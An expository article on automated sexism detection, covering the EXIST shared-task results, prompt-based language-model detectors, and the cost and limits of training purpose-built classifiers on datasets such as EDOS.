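EXIST, the competition that keeps every annotator's label, has a soft and a hard evaluation. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of EXIST 2025* that a system in the soft evaluation should give a tweet a 0.67 probability of being sexist if four of the six annotators called it sexist. In the hard evaluation, the system should match the majority label, and the organisers leave out the most disputed tweets, those on which the annotators split three against three.

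The best of 158 entries in the hard evaluation at EXIST 2025 had an F1 of 0.82 for identifying sexist tweets. *Mario at EXIST 2025* (2025) describes the system, a small open language model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) fine-tuned on the competition's data. The best soft score was 0.67, where 1 means that a system reproduced exactly how the annotators were split.

In EXIST's first task, a tweet counts as "sexist" if it reports or criticises sexism. For example, a woman's account of a stranger putting his hand on her leg in the subway is labelled sexist. A researcher who wants to find all discussion of sexism may prefer this definition, but a site that deleted every tweet flagged under it would delete victims' complaints.

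A second task, more relevant to moderation, asks systems to separate direct sexism from reports and condemnations of sexism. The Llama system came first again, but its macro F1 was only 0.57.

The 2026 EXIST competition covered only memes and TikTok videos. Volunteers also viewed the material while instruments recorded their eye movements and other bodily responses, according to *Why EXIST?*, a page from UNED, the Spanish university that organises the competition. In *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini Embedding 2 to turn each meme into a list of numbers and trained a small network to predict how the annotators' judgements would be split. They won the soft evaluation for sorting memes into five kinds of sexism, with a score of 0.35 out of 1, and came fourth for predicting whether a meme was sexist at all, with 0.54.

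Low scores partly reflect disagreement among annotators. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28 on whether the training memes were sexist, and 0.10 on whether they expressed misogyny or non-sexual violence. It uses bodily responses in an attempt to get a more objective signal.

Using viewers' physiological responses to detect sexist memes seems optimistic. Fasulo and colleagues compared brain activity recorded in 15,477 viewing sessions of sexist and non-sexist memes and found no difference using linear methods. More flexible methods might find one, and they did not test eye movements or heart rate in the same way. But even a clear signal would only show how a viewer reacted, not whether the meme was sexist, because people can react strongly to a meme that condemns sexism or feel nothing at one that expresses it.

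### Language models as sexism detectors

General-purpose language models can follow instructions to detect sexism without being trained on sexism labels. Plaza and colleagues report that in EXIST 2025, a team called NYCU-NLP compared two such models, given no examples, with a model trained for the task. The trained model did best. The team's three entries had F1 scores of 0.75, 0.64 and 0.64, while labelling every tweet sexist would have scored 0.57.

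*Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) tested several models on comments from GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. Given a prompt with brief definitions and no examples, all of the models recognised neutral comments well but were poor at recognising victim blaming and attempts to discredit women, which often sound like reasonable criticism.

Including examples in a prompt can help a model detect sexism, but adding more doesn't always improve the results. In *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (2025), which studied sexism in a West African language, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 0.87 with five examples and about 0.70 with ten. DeepSeek and Grok scored around 0.8 with five. GPT-5's drop may have come from the particular examples added, so it doesn't show that five is the right number, but it is a reason to test a prompt before using it. The models still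 struggled with subtle expressions.

The evidence on written policies is also mixed. Wang and Song put HateCheck's definition of hate speech into the prompt, but this did not reliably close the gap for women. A definition that describes benevolent sexism and gives examples might do more. Their experiment did not test this, because it used a general definition and blunt sentences.

There is even less direct evidence on benevolent sexism. In the study of British parliamentary speeches, Claude agreed moderately well with the human labels for benevolent sexism, though less well than for hostile sexism. So it detected a good deal of polite sexism that contained no swearing for a toxicity classifier to flag.

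Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But a short prompt seems a weak substitute for labelled data when the sexism is subtle. Combining a prompt with labelled data may work best. In SemEval-2023, Google's language model PaLM won at the four-category level with a prompt tuned on the competition's training data.

### What a purpose-built detector costs

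Training a sexism detector requires a definition of sexism, and the competitions used different ones. A tweet lamenting that a woman, as usual, had to give up her job for the family counts as sexist in EXIST's first task, but would not under EDOS's definition because it doesn't abuse women. Kirk and colleagues say that their labels reflect a few mostly Western viewpoints and that people may legitimately disagree about where sexism begins. The definition of toxicity is also contested, but people who use toxicity scores can more easily avoid the argument by treating them as a measure of rudeness.

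Good labels are also scarce. EDOS has 14,000 training texts, 3,398 of them sexist, while Jigsaw's public dataset has 1.8 million comments. Only 64 of the sexist texts are backhanded compliments, and only 47 are condescending advice. Adding more would require finding rare texts and paying trained people to read a lot of abuse, including rape threats. Kirk and colleagues' annotators worked on EDOS for two months.

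The resulting detector may do poorly on text from other sources. Park and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.887 on tweets like those it was trained on and 0.633 on simple sentences about women and men. The AUC of Nozza and colleagues' detector fell from 0.717 to 0.634 in a similar test. The sentences were artificial, and Park and colleagues tested for abuse of either sex, so these drops don't measure performance on another website. But Samory and colleagues found a comparable weakness when models trained on social media were tested on statements from psychological questionnaires.

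EDOS consists of posts from Gab and comments from 24 anti-feminist or related subreddits, all written between 2016 and 2018. This training data contains plenty of incel slang but very few examples of the put-downs a manager might write about a woman in a performance review.
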